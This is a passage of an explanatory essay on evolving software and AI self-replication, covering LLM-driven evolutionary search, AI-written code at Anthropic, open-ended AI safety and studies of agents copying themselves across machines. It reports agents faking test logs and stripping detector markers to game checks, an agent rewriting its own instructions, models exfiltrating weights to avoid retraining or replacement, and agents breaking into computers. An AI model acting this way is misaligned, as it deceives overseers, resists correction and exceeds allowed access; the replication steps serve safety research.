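In *One Half a Manifesto*, written partly in reply to Bill Joy's warnings, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) gave software's fragility as a reason not to expect it to evolve into anything impressive. He wrote that "software breaks before it bends", and that it has to be perfect in a world that runs on statistics. A small change to a gene often produces a slightly different animal, whereas deleting one bracket from a program may keep it from starting.

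Lanier also noted that researchers had spent more than a decade trying to produce software by Darwinian methods, with some impressive isolated successes but no improvement in software generally. He suggested that the difficulty might go beyond bad programming. He observed that in both nature and computing, whatever can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs become resistant to a drug within a few years, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can write a small web application in an afternoon, but it will look much like all the others.

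In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reviewed the field and found that nobody had yet evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human intervention. He blamed the amount of computation the task would require. In a passage quoted in a forum discussion of the paper, he adds that working programs are scattered across an enormous range of possibilities, with no smooth path from one to the next. Evolution does well when a slightly better design earns a slightly better score, as when an engineer thickens a beam by one per cent and can measure the improvement. But a program meant to decrypt a file gets no closer to success by having half of the correct steps, so evolution has no partial progress to select for.

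Yampolskiy also argued that to evolve a complex program, someone has to write a test that scores every way people might use it, and that this test may be as complex as the program itself. A participant in another exchange about *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* replied that evolution had produced complex functions in Avida when the rewards resembled those in biology. The Avida results support both points, since the hardest operation evolved only when researchers also rewarded easier ones. Yampolskiy's point about tests applies only to artificial selection, and parasites evolved in Tierra without anyone writing a test for parasitism.

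### Random edits that do no harm

Researchers can test Lanier's claim about fragility. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues took 22 programs, most of them in everyday use, and made hundreds of copies of each, with one random edit per copy. Each edit copied a statement or instruction to another place, deleted one, or swapped two. The researchers edited only code that the program's tests ran, since changes elsewhere would have passed automatically. They then counted how many of the altered copies still passed every test.

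On average, 36.8 per cent of the variants still passed their tests, and no program had a rate below 21.2 per cent. Poor tests explain only part of this result. Four simple sorting programs had tests that exercised every instruction, and 26.7 per cent of their variants still passed. The researchers also examined 35 surviving variants of one sorting program by hand and found that all of them did sort. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten had harmless changes to internal values, and six did unnecessary work.

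This seems to conflict with *Darwin Inside the Machines*, where Iliopoulos and colleagues write that the machine language of ordinary PCs tolerates mutations in only fractions of a per cent of the code. The two findings may be about different kinds of change. Schulte and his co-authors moved whole statements or instructions around, so a programmer or compiler had already written every piece of an edited program. A random change to the bytes of machine code can produce an instruction that makes no sense. Viruses are also easier to break by editing than most programs because, as Spafford noted, few contain superfluous code.

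The result matters more when edits accumulate. If each edit has a 36.8 per cent chance of being harmless, independently of the others, then a program that receives ten at once survives with probability

0.368¹⁰ ≈ 1/22,000.

But if someone tests the program after each edit and continues only from versions that pass, it takes about 27 attempts to accumulate ten harmless edits. Schulte and colleagues did this with a sorting program of fewer than 200 lines and reached working versions 250 edits away from the original. Further edits were also less likely to break the later versions.

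A harmless edit can become an improvement when conditions change. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 harmless variants of each, using tests that did not reveal the bugs. In eight of the 11 programs, at least one variant fixed the bug.

So Lanier exaggerated how easily software breaks. But Schulte and colleagues did not refute his scepticism about Darwinian evolution as a way to program, because they began with working programs that people had written. Random rearrangement fixed small faults in those programs but did not write new programs, which is the task Yampolskiy had in mind.

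### Edits written by a language model

A language model is a very different source of variation from random editing. It learns from a huge amount of text and code, so when asked to change a program, it usually writes something a programmer might have written. It can also make several changes that work only together. If a faster method requires a new data structure and matching changes in six other places, random editing would have to pass through a series of broken programs to reach it. A model can write all seven changes in one step.

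Researchers combine this with the ordinary machinery of evolutionary search, in a loop:

1. A controlling program picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs. It favours high scorers but sometimes picks others, in case they lead somewhere better.
2. It shows the parent to a language model, often with its score and a few other programs from the archive, and asks for an improved version.
3. It runs the new version on a test.
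4. It stores the new version with its score if the result is good enough, or different enough, to keep. Then it starts again.

The loop removes both obstacles that kept computer viruses from evolving, because every copy differs from its parent and a useful share of the differences work. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that researchers had long struggled to guide open-ended search towards results that people find meaningful. Language models help because they have learned a good deal about human preferences from their training data. The search can still take a lot of computation. FunSearch, an early system of this kind, needed about a million iterations to find a new rule for packing items into bins.

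Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, needs thousands of attempts, compared with millions for FunSearch. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and it shortened the training of Gemini models by about 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so it helped slightly to produce its own successors. But its users chose all these problems and wrote the scoring functions.

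The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the loop to the coding agents that do the rewriting. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and an evolving program that gives it tools and instructions. After 80 rounds, the agents' success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On a second benchmark it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other improvements, the agents gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and began producing several solutions and choosing between them. One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of AI-assisted work at the company, reports that models have since come close to full marks on SWE-bench.

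Some of the agents cheated. One faked a log of tests it had never run, and later treated the log as evidence that its changes worked. The researchers tried to select against this behaviour by rewarding agents that did not invent results. Their detector relied on special markers in the agents' output, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. This is the same kind of trick as deleting the file of correct answers, but here a language model wrote the changes, so the trick did not depend on a lucky accident.

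### Programs that compete with each other

In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the test stays the same while the programs improve, so both systems lack the continual pressure to change that Taylor considered necessary for open-ended evolution. Digital Red Queen, a 2026 project by researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI, tried to create that pressure with a game called Core War. As Schmidgall explains, two programs share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns executing one instruction, each trying to stop the other. In some of the game's most successful strategies, a program fills the memory with copies of itself.

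In each round of Digital Red Queen, a language model writes and revises programs until one does well against the champions of all earlier rounds. That program then joins the champions, so the next one faces a harder test. Over many rounds, the programs became better all round and did well against human-written opponents they had not faced before. Programs from separate runs also behaved more and more alike, though their code remained different. Biologists call this convergence, as when sharks and dolphins evolve similar shapes. It suggests that the contest favours a particular way of playing, and is some evidence against the hope that competition alone will keep producing new kinds of programs.

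Digital Red Queen is more like an ecosystem than AlphaEvolve is, because a program's opponents make up much of its test, but selection is still artificial. A program may copy itself a thousand times during a match, but those copies vanish when the match ends, and it has descendants in the next round only if the researchers' procedure picks it as a parent. Selection is also artificial in AlphaEvolve, where the user's scoring function determines which programs become parents, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the benchmark does. Schmidgall's much cruder programs had natural selection but very little useful variation. Language models have supplied that variation, but people still control which programs reproduce.

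### How much of AI development does AI do?

Companies also use models to write and test code in their everyday work, including the code that produces new models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on this, but they are self-reported, and the company has an interest in how capable its products appear.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with access to the company's best model as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure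 was somewhat lower. None of these numbers measures how much faster the models themselves improve, and engineers who write code faster may still have to wait for training runs to finish.

One of Anthropic's regular tests closely resembles the loop described above, but with a single model working on one program. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Staff set the goal and the checks in advance. In May 2025 the best model made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

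Claude had more freedom in an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each idea by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000 in computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

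Anthropic says that choosing goals is still Claude's main weakness, and that no system can yet design its own successor. The work is divided in a similar way in AlphaEvolve, where models propose code and people decide what counts as good. But this division is becoming less clear. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code for faults, and a Claude judge decides whether coding sessions succeeded for the company's statistics. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. A company in that position will be tempted to leave more of the checking to models. People would still have written the aims, but an unnoticed fault in the reviewing model would then affect which code survives, much as Ofria's flawed test did in Avida.

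### Can people control what they cannot foresee?

Open-ended AI would be harder to guide than a loop with a fixed test, because it would keep producing new kinds of things without a known goal. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, trace the difficulty to three aims that may not agree. The experimenter wants something, such as a useful and harmless intelligence. The search rewards something else that the experimenter hopes will lead there, such as survival in a simulated world. The agents that emerge then pursue aims of their own. Biological evolution, for example, rewarded reproduction but produced people, who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues consider this mismatch fortunate because they think most of what people value comes from it, but an experimenter could not count on the same luck.

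Sheth and her co-authors argue that the problem follows from the definition of open-endedness itself. Let *M*ₜ be everything an observer has learned from the first *t* products of a system, and let *L*(*M*ₜ, *A*) be the observer's expected error in predicting a product *A*. The system counts as producing novelty if, for any later product *A*ₜ′, there is a still later one, *A*ₜ*, that is harder to predict:

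*L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ₜ′) < *L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ₜ*).

An observer who stops learning at time *t* will therefore keep seeing products that are harder to predict than earlier ones. Sheth and colleagues argue that, as a result, a safety check on today's products cannot guarantee that future products will be safe.

The conclusion is sensible, but the definition supports less than it seems to. The prediction error has to keep rising, but it could rise by smaller and smaller amounts and never pass some modest limit. The error also measures every kind of surprise, most of which is unrelated to harm. A program that kept composing original piano music forever would satisfy the definition without endangering anyone. People can also often rule out a bad outcome without predicting what will happen instead. For example, they can't foresee a strong chess program's moves, but they know it won't empty a bank account, because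 it has no access to one. The definition also requires the observer's predictions to improve with a longer history, so an overseer who keeps watching is better off than one who tested the system only once.

Sheth and colleagues accept that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, but point to early signs in ordinary agents. In one reported case, an agent built with OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, set up a nightly task that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour. People noticed only two weeks later that it was acting differently. The case shows how an agent can drift from the version that someone checked, though it is an example of poor supervision rather than open-ended evolution.

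They also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which any gain in two must reduce the third. They offer no proof, and the claim cannot hold for every system. A team with a badly designed sandbox could improve it and gain safety without losing speed or novelty. The claim is more plausible for a team that already has good safeguards, since a person can examine only so many unfamiliar products in a day. One of their proposals is to limit how much each product may differ from the one before. This would make each step easier to check, but many small changes can still produce a large one. The sorting program that Schulte and colleagues edited passed its tests at each of 250 steps, and by the end it was far from the original.

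Breeding provides some encouragement. Ecoffet and colleagues note that people turned wolves into dogs, and that an experiment in breeding foxes for tameness succeeded within 30 generations. Neither wolves nor foxes had evolved to suit people, but people were still able to reshape them. The paper also gives two examples of failure. An attempt to increase honey production resulted in killer bees, and cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without reducing the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from these cases. One difference is that the fox breeders chose the parents of every litter, while nobody controlled which toads bred.

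## Can today's AI systems copy themselves, survive and evolve without people?

An AI system could multiply without human help, as the cane toads did, if it could obtain computing power and run copies of itself there on its own. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication. Copying the model is the easy part, because its weights are a file and computers copy files exactly. To get a copy running, the agent also has to get access to a powerful enough machine, set up the software that runs the model, and start a copy that can do all of this again. Several groups have tested these steps since 2024, and their results vary widely, partly because the groups left different amounts of the work to the agent.

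### The first tests

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, was the first to report that AI systems could copy themselves. OpenAI and Google had tested their own models and rated the risk of self-replication at the lowest level. The Fudan researchers used the companies' method to test two agents built on freely available models from Meta and Alibaba, and both succeeded. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 follow-up to the Fudan study, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

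The researchers had told the agents to replicate and had given them direct access to the place where the copy would run, so the agents didn't have to break in or pay for access. The agents showed that a model can install itself, much as a competent technician can install complicated software on a computer that someone has already unlocked.

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute divided self-replication into parts so that it could measure progress before any model could do the whole thing. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, describes 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, getting hold of a model's weights, replicating onto other computers, and keeping a copy running there. The models tested were good at dealing with companies that rent out computing power. They were worse at putting copies of themselves on other machines and keeping their access, and none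 could do everything.

In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time meets it. If replication required four such steps in a row with no retries, that model would succeed about once in 40,000 attempts. The institute warns that success on every part would not guarantee success on the whole. But scores on the institute's tests have risen quickly. Air and colleagues cite a later report in which the institute said they rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

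Success rates from different tests are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what counts as self-replication. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, recorded successes in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task, or 65 per cent. It counts both copying a local file and copying to a neighbouring machine as self-replication, although it rates the second as much harder and more dangerous. The combined rate is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could spread.

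### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, ran more than 1,000 trials to test the whole sequence at once. In each trial, they told an agent to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there, then left it to work without help. A trial counted as a success if the copy answered requests, whether or not it went on to copy itself.

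Some agents used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and others used closed models, whose weights their developers keep secret. The rates below leave out trials in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
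| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 | 81% |

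Some models' success rates depend heavily on how refusals are counted. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of its 124 trials. Its success rate is 19 per cent if those trials are excluded and 7 per cent if they count as failures. GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33 to 15 per cent when refusals count as failures. For open-weight models, the higher figures are the relevant ones, because anyone who downloads such a model can train it not to refuse.

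Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate is for installing a Qwen model, because Claude could not copy its own weights. This is not replication in the sense used here, since the Qwen model is different and weaker. If that model then tried to spread, it would succeed at Qwen's rate, because Claude itself would still be on Anthropic's servers. The result indicates what a future open-weight model as capable as Claude might do.

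Air and colleagues also tested whether copies of the Qwen models could make further copies. In one series, copies of Qwen3.5-122B faced new machines with different weaknesses, and succeeded in 9 per cent of trials at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes from a single instruction. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it.

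Even at a success rate of 6 per cent, a line of copies could continue if each agent had time for enough attempts. An agent would need about 17 attempts, on average, to copy itself once at that rate, and three at 33 per cent. A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent that always had a new machine to attack could make many attempts a day.

The trials did not test whether agents could find such machines themselves, because the researchers told each agent which computer to attack. They had built each computer with one easily exploited weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add. They had also left login details where an intruder who got in could find them, which is rare in real systems. Each computer had the expensive processors that large models need. Air and colleagues say that few servers on the internet have such processors, and that finding ones that are both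 reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in the Guardian, as quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the research was valuable but expected a much less frightening result in a company with even moderate monitoring. Another expert, Watkins, told Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, is much more worried. He said that soon nobody would be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself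 to thousands of computers.

O'Reilly and Ladish are partly talking about different places. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and a well-run bank should notice a transfer of that size into or out of its network. But Air and colleagues point out that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, which are also the places with suitable processors. The worst-defended of these places matter more to the argument than the average company.

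### Making up for failed attempts

Another 2026 study found that an AI worm can persist even when most of its attempts to break in are unreliable, because it copies itself continually until it is a swarm of independent agents all trying at once. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the study in his newsletter *Import AI*. He expects the internet to become an ecology of attacking and defending agents, where people may have to release their own agents to act as white blood cells.

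Using many agents raises the chance that at least one gets into a machine. If each agent has an independent 10 per cent chance, twenty agents have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. But the chances may not be independent when the agents are copies of the same model. If the machine has no fault that the model can find, twenty copies will fail just as one did. A swarm of identical agents is therefore much better at overcoming bad luck than a sound defence. Persisting through failed attacks also doesn't show that a swarm could survive the removal of copies that succeeded.

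### Replication on household devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report by its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. The team wanted to find out whether a small model could spread without the expensive processors that limited Palisade's agents. Household devices have far less computing power, but they are numerous and their owners seldom secure them well.

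In one of several separate experiments in the report, the researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 consumer devices, none of which could have held it alone. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) puts the price at about $55 per device and the speed at 0.39 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. At that speed, the model produces about 34,000 tokens a day. If it needed 100,000 tokens to work out how to copy itself, one copy would take about three days.

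In another experiment, an agent on a private network of eight simulated devices found the other seven, copied files to them and started a smaller model on each. The researchers had deliberately left the devices unprotected. The model directing the work ran on separate servers and, like Claude in Palisade's trials, was not itself copied. If the owner of those servers had switched them off, the spread would presumably have ended, unless the smaller models could continue it by themselves.

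Anthropic tested whether AI models could replicate themselves. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence reliably. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some of the security. No experiment showed replication through commercial data centres. Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* quotes two of the report's researchers, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

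Palisade's result is consistent with this. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model by Anthropic's measure, copied itself in a third of its trials, which is hardly reliable. Palisade's machines also had data-centre processors, so the model could run at normal speed without spreading itself over a dozen weak devices.

The most widely reported part of the study was a projection that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, as The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* put it. Anthropic's own wording, quoted in Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, is more cautious. Anthropic predicts that small models will "match this capability level" by the end of the year, and that small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. The projection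 would then be correct if a small model passed the simplified tests in December, even if nothing could yet spread outside a laboratory. Anthropic also called the timeline a rough projection, according to Qazinform.

Bonifacic (2026) assessed the report in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* on 31 October, when the projection had not yet come true and two months of the year remained. He considered the threat less novel than it seems.

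Others were more dismissive. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, said that running a very slow model on cheap devices was interesting engineering but not evidence that AI worms are spreading by themselves in the real world. Townhall, a conservative opinion site, accused Anthropic of combining two unconnected experiments. In *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, The Indian Express reported that some experts spoke of "vendor exaggeration" and others considered the warning hypothetical. Neither Meta nor Anthropic is neutral, because Meta competes with Anthropic and Anthropic has an interest in how capable AI appears.

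The complaint about stitching is accurate. Anthropic showed that weak devices can jointly run a model, and that a stronger model can spread a smaller one over unprotected devices, but it did not show a model doing both. The complaint is less convincing as a reason to ignore the report, because engineers often test the parts of a system before the whole. The missing piece is a more capable small model, which companies are trying to build for ordinary commercial reasons.

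### Would an agent copy itself without being told?

Palisade's trials measured whether models can replicate when told to, not whether they would try on their own. Air and colleagues review other studies relevant to whether models would try. In one, more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and were under operational pressure. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that a new model would replace them. Researchers also trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, it copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training.

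All of these behaviours had a specific trigger, and the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. Current models probably have no standing goal of copying themselves, but an agent might still do so if it helps with a task. Operators routinely run extra copies of a program when demand is high, and an agent managing a busy service might routinely do the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests agents in a similar role, in which they must keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shrinks it. It identifies agents that ignore resource limits or instructions not to proliferate as especially dangerous.

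In 2026, AI agents from more than one company broke into other organisations' computers without authorisation, but they did not copy themselves in these incidents. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) describes the break-ins at three of those organisations.

A person could also release a replicating agent on purpose. Air and colleagues think criminals and state-aligned groups are likely to want one, since worms are already a common weapon. The model's own tendencies would hardly matter. The person would need an open-weight model capable of the task, and would not have to steal the weights of a closed one.

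### What would a population of copies need?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed this danger in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". Air and colleagues summarise the threat as agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. The resources are computing power and either income to pay for it or a way to take it without paying.

Renting computing power is expensive. Air and colleagues put the price of a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Ten thousand copies would have to earn between $240,000 and $480,000 a day to keep running, and more to grow in number. RepliBench found models competent at obtaining computing power from commercial providers, but an agent would also have to earn the money to pay for it, and the tests reported here did not show one doing so.

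Stolen computing power costs nothing, but the owner may take it back. Agents that break into servers with good processors can run fast, but such servers are few and someone usually notices what the agents are doing. Agents on household devices would have far more machines to run on and less risk of discovery, but they would run very slowly. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's estimate that a population of agents on such devices would have "a doubling time of days".

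Suppose the doubling time is three days. Ten thousand is about 2¹³·³, so if nobody removes any copies, one copy becomes 10,000 after 13.3 doublings, or 40 days. In the notation of the condition for spread, each copy makes

*b* = ln 2 / 3 ≈ 0.231

new copies a day. Growth stops only if the death rate *d* is higher than this, which means that copies last, on average, less than

1 / 0.231 ≈ 4.3 days.

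The outcome is very sensitive to lifetimes near that figure:

| Average life of a copy | What happens to the population |
|---|---|
| Nobody removes any | One copy becomes 10,000 in 40 days |
| 10 days | One copy becomes 10,000 in 70 days |
| 5 days | One copy becomes 10,000 in about 10 months |
| 4 days | The population halves every 37 days |
| 2 days | The population halves every 2.6 days |

Defenders who remove copies after four days on average will eventually remove them all, but they will need well over a year to get from 10,000 copies down to the last one. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. If that figure applied here, the population would grow. It may not apply, because it describes human intruders, many of whom take care to stay hidden, whereas a model that uses most of a machine's processor is conspicuous. But the owner of a television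 is likely to take longer to notice than an organisation with a security team.

Defenders can also lower *b*. If they fix enough devices to make the doubling time six days, copies need to last 8.7 days for the population to grow. Anthropic recommends securing devices better to slow the spread, and monitoring and isolating infected machines to shorten the copies' lives. Even without these measures, *b* will fall as the copies run out of machines they can get into, as White and colleagues found with ordinary viruses. The 40-day figure assumes that *b* never falls, so it is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

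Even a shrinking population would be hard to eliminate completely because, as with ordinary worms, there would be no central point to shut off. An ordinary worm runs only where its author has prepared it to run, but Anthropic says an AI worm could work out how to use an unfamiliar device. One small model did get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware.

### What could differ between copies?

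Copies that survive might still never change. Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) that copying a weight file gives an exact duplicate, so a model that spreads only in this way cannot evolve. Palisade's chain of four machines fits his observation. At each step the agent passed on its weights, its software and the original instruction unchanged, so three generations of replication produced almost no variation for selection to act on.

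Air and colleagues found that agents arranged the files and settings differently on each new machine, which would make copies harder for a scanner to recognise. But each agent made these choices afresh, so the differences were no more heritable than those between copies of a polymorphic virus.

Heritable differences between copies with the same weights would have to come from something else, such as the instructions that a copy receives from its parent. If the parent rewrites the instructions instead of copying them exactly, it may leave out a detail or add one, and the copy may pass the new version on. An instruction to stop on a certain date could disappear this way, like the unneeded routine in the imaginary program of 100 instructions. Text is also much easier to move than weights. Air and colleagues mention a 2024 demonstration in which a piece of text spread between applications that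 used language models, without any model copying itself.

Copies can also inherit stored memory, which Anthropic tested. Digital Trends reports that copies of a model with 9 billion parameters read notes left by earlier copies, and that their success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. The model's weights did not change. Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to change so fast because they would inherit what their parents had learned, as these copies did. If the speed of spread depended mainly on the success of each attempt, this improvement would cut a three-day doubling time to 1.6 days. Copies would then have to last less than 2.3 days for the population to stop growing.

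As Digital Trends describes the experiment, the copies improved because they read more notes, not because lines with better notes left more copies. The experiment therefore did not measure natural selection. Outside a test, natural selection could also occur, because any note that helps an agent copy itself would spread with the extra copies. Mistakes could spread too if they did not interfere with copying.

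A copy could also train its weights further on whatever it had encountered, then pass the altered weights to its own copies. Hintze thinks this is the most promising way for a large model to combine easy copying with heritable change, and suggests calling it "Lamarckian self-modification". Researchers have built some of the components, including models that write their own training data. Hintze knows of no one who has let the training material itself vary, pass from parent to offspring and undergo selection, and he did not test this either.

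Finally, an agent might install a different model in place of its own. Claude did this in Palisade's trials because it had no choice. Anthropic considers a mixed swarm, with different models on different kinds of hardware, a more realistic worst case than a population of one model. Changing the model can change an agent's abilities far more than any note can, but it is doubtful how much the offspring would inherit. If Claude installs Qwen and Qwen then installs Qwen, none of the descendants run Claude. Only the task and perhaps the notes would be passed on, so only they would evolve.

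Researchers have measured inherited improvement in only one of these four sources, and none of the tests of capable agents has measured selection among copies. The ecosystem scenario of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in which selection happens without breeders, requires both.

### Evolution in very small models

Hintze did observe all of Lewontin's conditions together, but in tiny models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Following von Neumann's plan, each model writes a text that serves both as a program to build and train a new model and as what that model learns to write. The models occasionally write a wrong character, and these errors are the mutations. A sealed environment runs the programs, much as Tierra did, and stops offspring from copying their parents' weights.

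In one line of descent, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and all the others were broken. But when Hintze added text that the program ignored, a harmless error appeared there, and all 20 offspring of that mutant inherited it. This second result weakens what would otherwise look like strong support for Lanier's view that software breaks rather than tolerating small changes.

He then let a hundred deliberately poor replicators compete for 16 generations. Each had the same amount of computation and could use whatever it did not need for its own training to produce offspring. Nobody scored the models. Those that copied themselves accurately and with little computation left more working descendants. The share of offspring that were exact copies rose from about 5.5 per cent in the first generation to 92 per cent in the last. Two mutations, which every survivor carried, accounted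 for the change.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze chose the parents by how fast they copied themselves. The fastest was a mutant that hardly trained its offspring at all, and it took 99 of the 100 places among the parents in the seventeenth generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later.

Hintze also tried letting the weights mutate at random as a model copied them, which avoids the computation that training requires. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and rewarded them for doing a simple task. Working models' scores on the task rose from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent, then stopped improving. At the highest rate, most populations died out because damage accumulated faster than selection removed it. Twelve other populations stopped changing because a mutation had disabled the instruction that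 caused mutations. Models with that mutation took over because none of their offspring were defective.

He concludes that evolution in such systems may limit itself. Unlike an organism copying its genes, a language model can copy its weights perfectly, and selection will often favour the models that do. The argument holds for random changes to weights, most of which do harm. It is weaker for changes that a capable model makes to its own notes and instructions, because many of those will be useful, and a lineage that stopped making them would be outcompeted by one that continued. The environment in the experiment also stayed the same. If defenders had been learning to recognise and delete the type that had stopped changing, the types that still varied would have had an advantage.

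Copies of a capable model could adapt to obstacles even without evolving. An ordinary computer worm doesn't change until its author changes it, but an agent can read an error message and try something else. Agents with identical weights can also act differently from one another. Identical copies do give defenders one advantage, because they all share the same weaknesses.

Hintze's method of training each offspring from scratch takes far too much computing time for large models. He tried it with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters and is among the smallest language models in general use. The offspring learned from text that the parent generated. After about two days on a rented data-centre processor, the offspring could write out the self-copying program almost perfectly, but its advantage over guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Hintze estimates that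 producing a population of 100 better-trained offspring would take a consumer graphics card four and a half years.

A model of that size also could not have written the program itself. When Hintze gave the job to a range of models, five of nine leading ones wrote a working program whose offspring also reproduced. Two open-weight models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, also succeeded, but none of the eighteen models he ran on his own machines did. The smallest that succeeded is 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B. At present, then, the models that can design a replicator are too expensive to evolve in this way. Hintze is more immediately concerned about the tiny models, which cost almost nothing to breed. One of them evolved a perfect solution to a simple game in 107 steps, and he thinks someone could already breed such a replicator to exploit a security weakness instead.

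## What did Bill Joy propose to give up, and what did his critics answer?

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had earlier raised a broader version of Hintze's worry that someone could cheaply breed a harmful replicator. He did so in a long essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy had helped found Sun, written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and worked on the programming language Java. Markoff (2000), a news report on the essay, called him an unlikely prophet because such warnings usually came from outside the industry.

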